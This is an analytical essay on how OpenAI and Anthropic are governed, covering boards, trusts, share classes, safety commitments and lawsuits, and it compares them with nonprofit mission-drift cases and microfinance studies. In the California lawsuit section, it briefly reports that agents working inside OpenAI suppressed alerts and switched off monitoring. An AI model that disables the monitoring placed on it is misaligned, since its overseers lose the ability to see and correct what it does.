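In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. He had led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions until 2021, and later founded a nonprofit in the same field. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined the boards of both the foundation and the company, but the foundation made him only a non-voting observer at the company. He therefore became the second director serving the foundation alone, seven weeks before the deadline. He was still advising the US government on AI safety, and agreed to stay out of all its work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations.

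Under the memorandum, "at least one current NFP director" is to serve only the nonprofit. Read strictly, this means that someone already on both boards in October 2025 should have left the company's board. Delaware requires only that the foundation have two directors who do not serve on the company's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly meets that condition.

A year after the deal, campaigners published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company on its commitments. The report concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control but not its intent, since nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board as well. It calls Christiano's appointment a public-relations move, while the foundation says it wants people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The appointment came weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which makes the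 report's explanation plausible, but it is useful whatever the motive because it gives a critic of the industry's safeguards a vote on the safety committee.

The *OpenAI Report Card* also lists personal interests revealed in the Musk trial. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Altman had more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. None of this proves that OpenAI overpaid. OpenAI describes all the foundation's directors at the time of the deal, except Altman, as independent. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies and leaves the company's board to judge whether a director's outside interests compromise their independence.

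The campaigners' charge that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is true of its tax filings but not of its legal mission. Earlier filings described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need to generate financial return. The filing for 2024 says only that OpenAI aims to ensure AGI benefits all of humanity. That shorter wording goes back to the 2018 charter, and both states required the nonprofit to keep the mission in its legal certificate unchanged. Delaware's summary of that mission still mentions safe development, and Taylor maintains that the mission is the same as ever. The edit therefore changed no legal duty, but the deleted phrase about financial return had stopped being true some time before, and its removal fairly reflects how far OpenAI had moved.

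The report card's other evidence on safety is that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams over about two years, the last shortly before the Hugging Face attack. A company can close a team and spread its work among others, so this alone does not show that OpenAI does less safety research. Figures for the staff and computing power devoted to safety would show whether it does. The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the company could include those figures.

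### What the Musk verdict left open

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so OpenAI won the case. The court never decided whether the 2019 subsidiary or the 2025 recapitalisation was consistent with the purpose for which donors gave.

The agreement with California does not settle it either. Bonta reserved all his rights in the memorandum, and his promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him complete and accurate information.

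### The share offering

In June 2026 OpenAI filed initial paperwork to sell shares to the public. Bracy (2026) wrote *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* on behalf of a coalition of more than 50 groups that wants the federal securities regulator to delay the offering until OpenAI explains its governance risks. The coalition's warning to investors is also some of the best evidence of nonprofit control, because it stresses that the foundation can choose the board without owning ordinary shares and must legally put its mission above the share price.

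The foundation would keep its powers after a listing for as long as it holds the Class N shares. But the listing would bring in many more shareholders with a reason to want those powers weakened. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the shares and the safety committee's contract will remain in place after the offering.

OpenAI has postponed its IPO in any case. In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By 1 December, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027.

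### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about it. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring.

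OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

Thirteen months earlier, Bonta had accepted the recapitalisation on the understanding that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He filed the suit in the San Francisco court that the memorandum names for disputes, but according to Boone the grounds are public nuisance and deception, which Bonta could also have used against a company not controlled by a charity.

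## Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had shareholders since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. It was never a charity, so no attorney general could hold it to a charitable purpose as Jennings and Bonta did with OpenAI. Its founders instead tried to build a purpose into an investor-owned company through its charter and a trust that chooses most of the directors. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

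### A purpose in the charter

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it filed before selling shares to the public. Its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the company's purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Because building and selling powerful AI is part of that purpose, a critic who thought Anthropic had departed from it would have to show that the company was doing this irresponsibly, which is much harder than showing that a hospital has closed.

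The listing made the charter easier to enforce. Shareholders now need only $2 million in shares to sue, whereas suing an unlisted PBC requires a 2% stake, which would be worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected. But a shareholder might also sue the company for spending too much on its mission.

Anthropic also reports on its purpose more often than the law requires. In the foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, promises a report every year and writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The company assesses itself under five headings, and the trust adds a closing commentary.

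### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It has seats for five trustees, who hold no shares in the company and serve one-year terms. Trustees elect their own successors, though the founders helped choose the first group. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor, who called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

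Four seats were filled when Anthropic filed in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Only Shah remains from the original five. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

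Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body, "not an AI safety body". The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs had helped Harvard's arts and sciences faculty get access to Claude and other models. He had therefore advised a customer of Anthropic, which is a much weaker tie than the shareholdings of UL's trustees.

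In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would choose a majority of the board within four years, or sooner if the company raised enough money. The trust picked its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024. By April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, it had chosen four of the seven directors.

The trust lost that majority a month later, when Kreps resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust had still not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. The trust had the right to a majority throughout, but did not use that right for at least four months.

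### What the trustees can and cannot do

The trust can stop company decisions only indirectly, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to stop them. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the filing denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and appoint or remove directors. The charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

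No trustee therefore has the power that OpenAI's safety committee has to halt the release of a model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit rule in the filing requiring management to defer even to the board on such decisions. The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

Unlike a charity's purpose, the trust's purpose has no public official to enforce it. When Anthropic set up the trust, its lawyers explained that the company could enforce the trust agreement, as could shareholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees and the company could make most changes by agreement. Large majorities of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power.

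Anthropic kept the agreement private for three years, so outsiders could not check these terms. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the company published the agreement with the October filing. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

Anthropic's staff will have their own class of voting shares, which they lose if they join a competitor. These shares give them a formal power that influential groups elsewhere, such as OpenAI's staff in 2023, did not have. Many of them joined because of the company's mission, but they also own a lot of ordinary stock. If a trust-appointed board slowed the company down and the share price fell, the people able to overrule the trust would lose money too.

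### One share with half the votes

Anthropic has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than founders | Limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
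| T | The trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |

Classes F and T consist of a single share each. The founders' share decides most shareholder votes, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Issuing more stock cannot dilute its voting power, whereas the nonprofit's extra votes at UL Solutions depend on how much of the company it owns. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing discloses to public investors that they can outvote the founders on almost nothing.

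The seven founders in the voting group are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) notes in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the group leaves out Mann, whom the company still calls a co-founder. If a majority of the group cannot agree on how to vote, the group's votes are divided in the same proportion as those of Class A holders.

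Founder control ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect the minority of directors, while the trust would keep its majority, which has no expiry date. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Replacing the whole board would then take longer.

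Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Each owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, which would be worth about $21 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. After the donations, the seven founders would together own about 2% of the company and still hold 50.1% of the voting power on most matters.

The pledges reduce the founders' personal gain from growth, though $4 billion each is still a large incentive. They may not much reduce the founders' interest in the share price, because founders who care about the causes they support will want their donated shares to be worth more. Management may also keep the votes of some donated shares, since Rijo found two agreements that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of charitable shareholders.

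Anthropic has set aside another 5% of its stock for a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation. The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a wholly owned company instead of a charity so that Anthropic can choose freely between forms of giving. But this means Anthropic still owns the money. If a later board changed its mind about giving the money away, no attorney general could insist that it was charitable property, as California's officials did with Blue Cross.

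### Amazon, Google and the computing bill

Anthropic justifies taking investors' money by arguing that safety research has to be done on the most capable models, and that a company selling such models has more influence over rivals and governments. Those models need enormous computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz, who counts more kinds of commitment, puts the total at about $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the leases alone equal about six years of revenue at that rate.

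The companies that sell Anthropic computing power are also among its main investors. According to Rijo, Amazon and Google both release money when Anthropic meets milestones. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contracts. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%.

Neither Amazon nor Google can vote its Class N shares, which protects Anthropic from capture through shareholder votes. But HGS controlled TIGR through the terms of its funding, not through votes. Anthropic could likewise lose some of Google's money if it delayed a model for safety reasons and missed a revenue target.

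It could probably afford to. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. The leases will put pressure on Anthropic for longer than any single investor, because it will have to pay them whether or not it judges its next model safe to sell. So far this is evidence that Anthropic depends on commercial income, but it does not show that Amazon or Google has changed a safety decision.

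### From holding Claude back to racing

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it for research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun offering Claude once the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed. Anthropic resisted commercial pressure by giving up the chance to be first in a huge new market, although nobody then knew how large it would be.

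In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of danger and set out the safeguards each level required. If a model's abilities called for safeguards that Anthropic did not yet have, the company promised to stop training more powerful models until it had them, regardless of what competitors did.

Anthropic made the tests more flexible in October 2024, saying the change reflected a year's experience of using them, but it kept the promise. In May 2025 the company narrowed the required protection against theft by its own employees. Days later it released Claude Opus 4 with the next level of safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The weaker theft rule was convenient for the launch, but the extra safeguards were a burden that Anthropic could have argued was unnecessary. Together, the two decisions are consistent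 with either drift toward commercial incentives or resistance to them.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that a pause by one company would not help anyone. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some of them. It would still consider a delay if it believed that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

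The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it made the promise and also had competitors. By the time it dropped the promise, its models were much closer to the point where the promise might require it to stop, and stopping would have cost far more. Dropping a commitment as it becomes expensive is good evidence of drift. The new reports are a real gain because they give outsiders more information, but they don't oblige Anthropic to stop.

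The trust structure did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its best-known safety commitment. The company's policy requires the board to approve revisions after consulting the trustees, and directors chosen by the trust were already on the board. Those directors may have agreed with the argument for the change on its merits.

The October filing moves further from Anthropic's position in 2023, when it said it did not wish to accelerate the field. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company without waiting for others, but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also told investors that using AI to build better AI is central to its business, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. This is the clearest change of direction in the company's history, and Anthropic gives competition as the reason.

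### The Pentagon's terms

The best evidence of resistance comes from the same month as the policy change. Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and the department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei said current models were too unreliable for such weapons, and he considered such surveillance incompatible with democracy. The government replied that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

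When Anthropic held out, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In a March court filing, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the company could lose up to several billion dollars of that year's revenue.

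The courts have disagreed about the designation. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On 25 September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to a November summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

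Refusing had some commercial benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and some customers and engineers may prefer a company that turns down the military. But Anthropic could not have counted on these benefits when it refused, and it held its position after the government made the consequences clear. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the dispute could lead investors to value the shares less by reminding them that profit was not the company's only duty.

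The dispute shows that Anthropic will give up revenue to keep a limit it has chosen. It is weaker evidence of whether the company would stop building a more powerful model, because the contract was worth only about 1% of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter, and refusing it did not put Anthropic's technology behind OpenAI's or Google's.

### Restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of what it called a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. Two months later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model.

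Anthropic gave up some sales in those two months. According to its public benefit report, security teams using Claude for defense found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. But a restricted launch also advertises how powerful a model is, and the first users included large companies that might become customers. A review by the research group Epoch AI found a real advance in exploiting software flaws and a less certain one in finding them, so the caution had some technical basis. The decision looks like mild resistance to commercial pressure, though a purely commercial company that feared being blamed for a wave of attacks might have done the same.

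Anthropic also took Mythos and Fable offline for a time in June during a dispute with the Trump administration over their cybersecurity, according to 杨's article *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Because the government was pressing the company at the time, the withdrawal is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done on its own.

### "Not a safe AI company"

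On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The organisers counted more than 1,000 signers within a week, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The main charge was that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the pause commitment.

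Anthropic's main answer, already given in the policy and the filing, was that less careful companies would take the lead if it slowed down alone. The following week it responded to an Axios report that many of its employees thought its strongest models were too dangerous to release. It said that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back.

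Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, had offered a partial defence in October. He credits the company with taking bold stands at considerable sacrifice but calls some of its other conduct deeply disappointing. In his view, a company can be the best of the available developers and still fall short of what the situation requires. Much of the disagreement arises because Anthropic's defenders tend to compare it with its rivals, while the statement compares its conduct with its own warnings.

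By that second standard, the charge is largely fair. The signers accurately describe what Anthropic is building and what it has said about the danger. Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would not make the world safer, but it can't attribute its decision to continue to its shareholders. The founders gave themselves 50.1% of most votes so that investors could not overrule them, and the trust chooses most of the board. If they decided that the next model was too dangerous to train, the public shareholders could do little except sell their shares.

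## Which structural features went with resistance

Freedom from shareholder control does not determine how an organisation responds to commercial pressure. Anthropic's founders can outvote their investors on most matters, and SDC had no investors when its trustees voted to convert it. The table compares sixteen organisations on seven other features, mostly as they were around the time of each organisation's main decision. Several entries simplify disputed facts.

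| Organisation | Outside veto | Income from one payer | Need for capital | Staff equity | Main asset | Activity limits set in advance | Board independence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDC | Air Force, consented | 80%, Air Force | Moderate | None before conversion | Contracts and staff, saleable | Bidding ban, 1963–66 | Trustees could not own shares | Converted 1969, sold 1980 |
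| MITRE | Sponsoring agencies | High, a few agencies | Low | None | Advice, hard to sell | Federal ban on competing | Unclear | Stayed nonprofit |
| Battelle | Ohio courts | Low | Low | None | Xerox shares, saleable | Founder's will | Unclear | Stayed nonprofit, paid out $80m |
| TIGR | None | High, HGS | High | None | Gene data, sold in advance | Set by HGS | Unclear | Captured, left in 1997 |
| Sanger Centre | Funder's grant terms | High, Wellcome Trust | High, met by grants | None | Gene data, open at once | Release rule | Unclear | Data stayed free |
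| Blue Cross of California | State commissioner | Low | Claimed | Unclear | Insurer, saleable | Few | Unclear | Converted, $3.2bn to charity |
| CareFirst | State commissioner, refused | Low | Claimed, not shown | Bonuses instead | Insurer, saleable | Few | Relied on conflicted advice | Sale blocked 2003 |
| Mozilla | None over search deals | About three-quarters, Google | High running costs | None | Code open, name and users not | None binding | Foundation appoints company's board | Nonprofit, dependent on Google |
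| Redis | None | Low | Investors' money | Likely | Old code open | Licence only | Answers to investors | Restricted licence 2024, reopened 2025 |
| Linux Foundation | Rival members | Low | Low | None | Code open | Broad purpose | Companies choose most seats | Code open, individuals lost their vote |
| PIR (.org) | ICANN, refused | Low | Low | None | Registry, saleable | Price cap, lifted 2019 | Backed the sale | Sale blocked 2020 |
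| edX | State officials and court, approved | Low | High, to match rivals | None | Site saleable, software open | Few before the sale | Close to two universities | Sold 2021 |
| UL Solutions | None over share sales | Low | Low | Yes | Partly sold, votes kept | None on strictness | Overlaps with parent | Listed 2024, nonprofit in control |
| Novo Nordisk | Danish regulator, over statutes | Low | Met from profits | Some | Controlling shares, not for sale | Foundation's statutes | Shares a chair with its foundation | Independent, commercial in conduct |
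| OpenAI | Two attorneys general, until 2025 | Low, but early capital from Microsoft | Extreme | Yes | Models, closed | Profit caps, removed | Nine of eleven directors overlap | Recapitalised, nonprofit in control |
| Anthropic | None | Low, but capital from Amazon and Google | Extreme | Yes | Models, closed | Pause promise, dropped 2026 | Trust may choose a majority | Listed 2026, mixed record |

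### Outsiders who can refuse

An outside veto is the best supported of the seven features. At CareFirst and at .org's registry, the board voted for a sale and an outside party with nothing to gain from it refused. Both refusals came with published reasons, so the mechanism is clear. The threat of refusal can also be enough, as when OpenAI dropped its first restructuring plan before either attorney general went to court. Herpfer and colleagues found the same pattern among thousands of hospitals, where binding vetoes reduced conversions but requirements only to give notice did not.

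But a regulator with a veto may still approve a sale. Massachusetts allowed the sale of edX, which was losing money, whereas ICANN was dealing with a profitable registry and could refuse with little downside. The two Blue Cross plans are easier to compare, since both were large insurers whose regulators could block them. California's commissioner used that power to raise the price, while Maryland's kept the insurer nonprofit. The difference may be due as much to timing as to the two officials, because Maryland ruled seven years after California settled and had a stricter law on payments to executives and a decade of other states' mistakes to learn from.

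Mozilla and the Linux Foundation kept their code open without any regulator's help, so a regulator's veto isn't necessary to resist commercial pressure either. Regulators also had no veto over CareFirst's withdrawal from Medicaid or Mozilla's contracts with Google.

### Who pays, and on what terms

SDC, MITRE, TIGR and the Sanger Centre each relied heavily on one payer or a few related ones. Two of the four kept their purpose, one in each pair. The share of income from one source therefore does not explain the difference within either pair, although it is the first factor resource dependence theory would suggest examining.

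The payers' terms explain more, because a dominant payer can keep an organisation to its purpose as effectively as it can divert it. MITRE's sponsors promised it steady work in return for a ban on competing, while SDC was under a similar ban without that promise. HGS bought the rights to TIGR's discoveries, whereas the Wellcome Trust required the Sanger Centre to give its discoveries away.

The cases in each pair also differ in other ways. SDC's programmers had skills that software firms wanted to buy, and MITRE's advisers competed less with industry. Sulston believed in free data before the Trust paid him. edX, Redis and UL had many customers, and all three still moved toward investors.

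### Capital and shares

edX needed capital and .org did not. A need for capital is also consistent with what happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the hospitals that converted. An organisation that can't pay for its work from donations or income has to offer investors something, usually returns or control. A rich enough charity can remove that pressure by funding the work, as one did at the Sanger Centre. But UL Solutions listed its shares without raising any money for itself, and CareFirst said it needed capital when the state's own advisers did not find that it did. An organisation's claim that it needs capital is therefore poor evidence until somebody outside has checked its accounts.

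No pair of cases isolates the effect of staff equity. Neither SDC nor MITRE offered it, and SDC's staff left for companies that did, which suggests that equity at a rival can matter as much as equity at one's own employer. The owners of edX and .org tried to sell without any staff shareholders pushing them. Anthropic's employees own a lot of stock, but the company still turned down the Pentagon's terms. The superstakeholder theory remains plausible for OpenAI in 2023, but the other cases add little support.

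### Open assets and advance limits

Redis and its fork Valkey are the closest case here to an experiment, because the company-held and foundation-held versions started from the same code. Redis could tighten its licence alone, which no single company can do to Valkey. The comparison is somewhat biased in the foundation's favour, since people who objected to the new licence started Valkey, and the fork is less than three years old. WordPress shows that a foundation dominated by one person does not give the same protection.

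Giving an asset away leaves a later board with less to sell, but it protects only what the organisation has released. Harvard and MIT sold the edX site and its user base while the software stayed open, and Google pays Mozilla for the attention of Firefox users even though the browser's code is open.

Limits set in advance lasted longest where someone outside the organization could enforce them. Purchasing rules bind MITRE, and a court could hold Battelle to its founder's will. In contrast, OpenAI removed its own profit caps, and Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause. Two cases don't fit this pattern. ICANN could have enforced the price cap that protected .org's users but lifted it, and Anthropic kept its self-imposed limits on military use even when they became expensive.

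### Boards

Board independence has the weakest record. SDC's trustees could not own shares, yet they voted unanimously to convert. OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but he was back within days. Independence gives directors a reason to resist, but it doesn't give them the staff, money or computers to do so.

The cases may also understate how often boards resist. A proposed sale reaches a regulator only after the board has approved it, and directors who turn a buyer away at the first meeting leave almost no record. A list of disputed sales will therefore make regulators look firmer than boards.

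### Microfinance lenders

Larger samples avoid some of this. The best sample is of microfinance lenders, which make very small loans to people without access to banks. Many began as charities, and some later became companies. The 2007 share offering of one, Banco Compartamos in Mexico, made a handful of people $450 million. Researchers usually measure drift by average loan size, because they assume that poorer people borrow less.

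Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, studied 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008, using data collected by rating agencies. They found no general mission drift. The average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although average income in developing countries nearly doubled over that period. Group lending and rural lending grew, but slightly fewer lenders favoured women.

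Their explanation starts from a lender's accounts. If one leaves out deposits and risk, a lender's average loan must satisfy

average loan = (profit per borrower + cost per borrower) / margin,

where the margin is what the lender earns on each dollar lent, after paying for the dollar. Suppose the margin is 20 cents, each borrower costs $60 to serve, and the lender wants $10 of profit from each. The average loan has to be $350. A lender that wants $20 of profit needs loans of $400, and its poorest customers may not want that much. But if it also cuts its costs to $50, it can go back to $350.

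The data fit this account. Loan sizes rose with both profit and cost per borrower, and the effect of cost was more than 1.5 times that of profit. Pressure for profit pushed lenders toward bigger loans, but falling costs offset this.

The lenders were not a random sample, since most sought a rating to attract funders. Those with small loans may also have joined the sample late, which would lower the average loan size even if no lender changed its conduct. And the data end before 2010, when aggressive lending in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh left many borrowers with debts they could not repay.

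In a panel of all lenders, changes at the few that convert can also be hard to see. *From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) followed 66 lenders that converted. Their average loan rose from $566 to $1,368, with a jump in the year of conversion and the year after. Interest charges fell from 39.5% to 33.6% of the sum lent, and the researchers attribute 3.9 percentage points of that fall to the conversion. The average number of savers rose from about 8,000 to 53,000.

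These gains are real, but they may have gone to different people than the lenders served before. A large loan costs less to administer per dollar than a small one, so some of the cheaper credit may reflect a shift to borrowers who take larger loans. Mersland, who worked on both studies, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the lenders might have moved upmarket, or that better funding might have let them offer existing customers loans that suited them. Average loan size doesn't show which explanation is right.

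A much larger comparison, *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions*, covers 2,102 lenders from 2002 to 2016. For-profit lenders had more borrowers and larger loans but were no more profitable. The evidence on loan size is weak because the estimated effect is hard to believe, at nearly twice the average loan in the whole sample, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

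Results in this field depend a good deal on method. Reichert combined 274 findings from 61 studies and found that studies using the Mix Market, a popular database, were less likely to report a trade-off between serving the poor and making money, while studies that measured efficiency were more likely to report one. The 2,102 lenders come from the Mix Market, so their larger loans appeared in data that are less likely to show a trade-off.

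### Nonprofits that earn their income

Surveys of other nonprofits find a weak link between commercial income and drift. *More Easy to Serve Inc* (Suykens, Hvenmark and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the leaders of 935 nonprofits in Belgium, Sweden and the United States, asking whether they sometimes put people who were easy to reach ahead of people with complex needs. About one in five agreed to some degree.

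Each extra percentage point of commercial income went with a rise of about 0.01 on a nine-point scale of agreement, so an organisation funded entirely by sales would score only about one point higher than a similar one with no sales. Going from the least to the most competition for money from any source went with a difference of about 1.2 points. Working as a government contractor made no clear difference. The leaders described their own conduct, and fewer than one in five of those sent the survey completed it, so the true figures could be higher.

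The kind of commercial income may matter more than the amount. Using data on American arts organisations, Levine Daniel and Kim (2018), in *The scale of mission-embeddedness as a nonprofit revenue classification tool*, distinguished between income from the mission itself, such as concert tickets, and unrelated income, such as valet parking. Mission income went with higher attendance, and unrelated income with lower. The first result is unsurprising, because an orchestra that sells more tickets will nearly always have more people in its seats. Attendance also doesn't show whether people who can't pay are excluded. Hung and Berrett (2023), in *When Are Commercialized Nonprofits Less Likely to Offer Free Access?*, found that more commercial performing-arts groups offered less free access.

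*Predicting Mission Alignment and Preventing Mission Drift* (Ma, Jing and Han, 2018) compared the wording of nonprofits' mission statements with their descriptions of their programmes. The match was closer where more money came from service fees or individual donors, and looser where more came from other organisations. That fits the idea that a big institutional funder can pull a nonprofit away from its purpose, though a skilled writer can make a programme sound closer to the mission than it is. In a survey of 336 Chinese nonprofits, *Advocating with a commercial mindset* found that campaigning on public policy rose with the commercial share of income up to a point, then fell as that share grew further.

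None of these studies supports the view that earning money usually corrupts a nonprofit. But they measure averages among mostly ordinary organisations, few of which ever faced an offer like the ones made for .org or CareFirst.

### Why famous cases mislead

The organisations in the table are there because something notable happened to them, and choosing cases by their outcomes can badly mislead. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gives an example. Scholars who studied fast-growing economies such as South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil noticed that all of them had kept their trade unions weak, and concluded that weak unions helped growth. In a sample of East Asian countries, labour repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. When Geddes added slow-growing countries from the rest of the developing world, many of which had also repressed their unions,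 the figure fell to 7% and the relationship turned slightly negative.

The same mistake is easy to make with nonprofits. Someone who studied only SDC, edX and OpenAI might conclude that competition from well-funded companies forces nonprofits to convert. Testing that would require also studying nonprofits that faced such competition and did not convert. Nine in ten of the hospitals that Herpfer and colleagues followed never converted, and almost nobody has written their histories.

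Adding known resisters such as MITRE and the Sanger Centre helps, but people remember those for unusual reasons too. The choice of comparison group is also debatable, a problem that *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, treats as central. Counting every nonprofit would include thousands, such as food banks, that investors have no interest in buying. It would be fairer to count only those that received a serious offer, but refused offers often stay secret.

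### Ten features and twelve cases

Even a well-chosen sample can mislead if it is small. For example, a sample might contain six organisations that resisted and six that drifted, and six of the twelve might have a feature unrelated to the outcome.

There are 924 ways to choose which six of the twelve cases have the feature. In one of them, all six are resisters. In another 36, five are resisters and one is a drifter. An analyst would find either pattern striking, because the feature would match the outcome in at least ten of the twelve cases. If the six were chosen at random, the chance of getting either pattern would be 37 in 924, or 4%.

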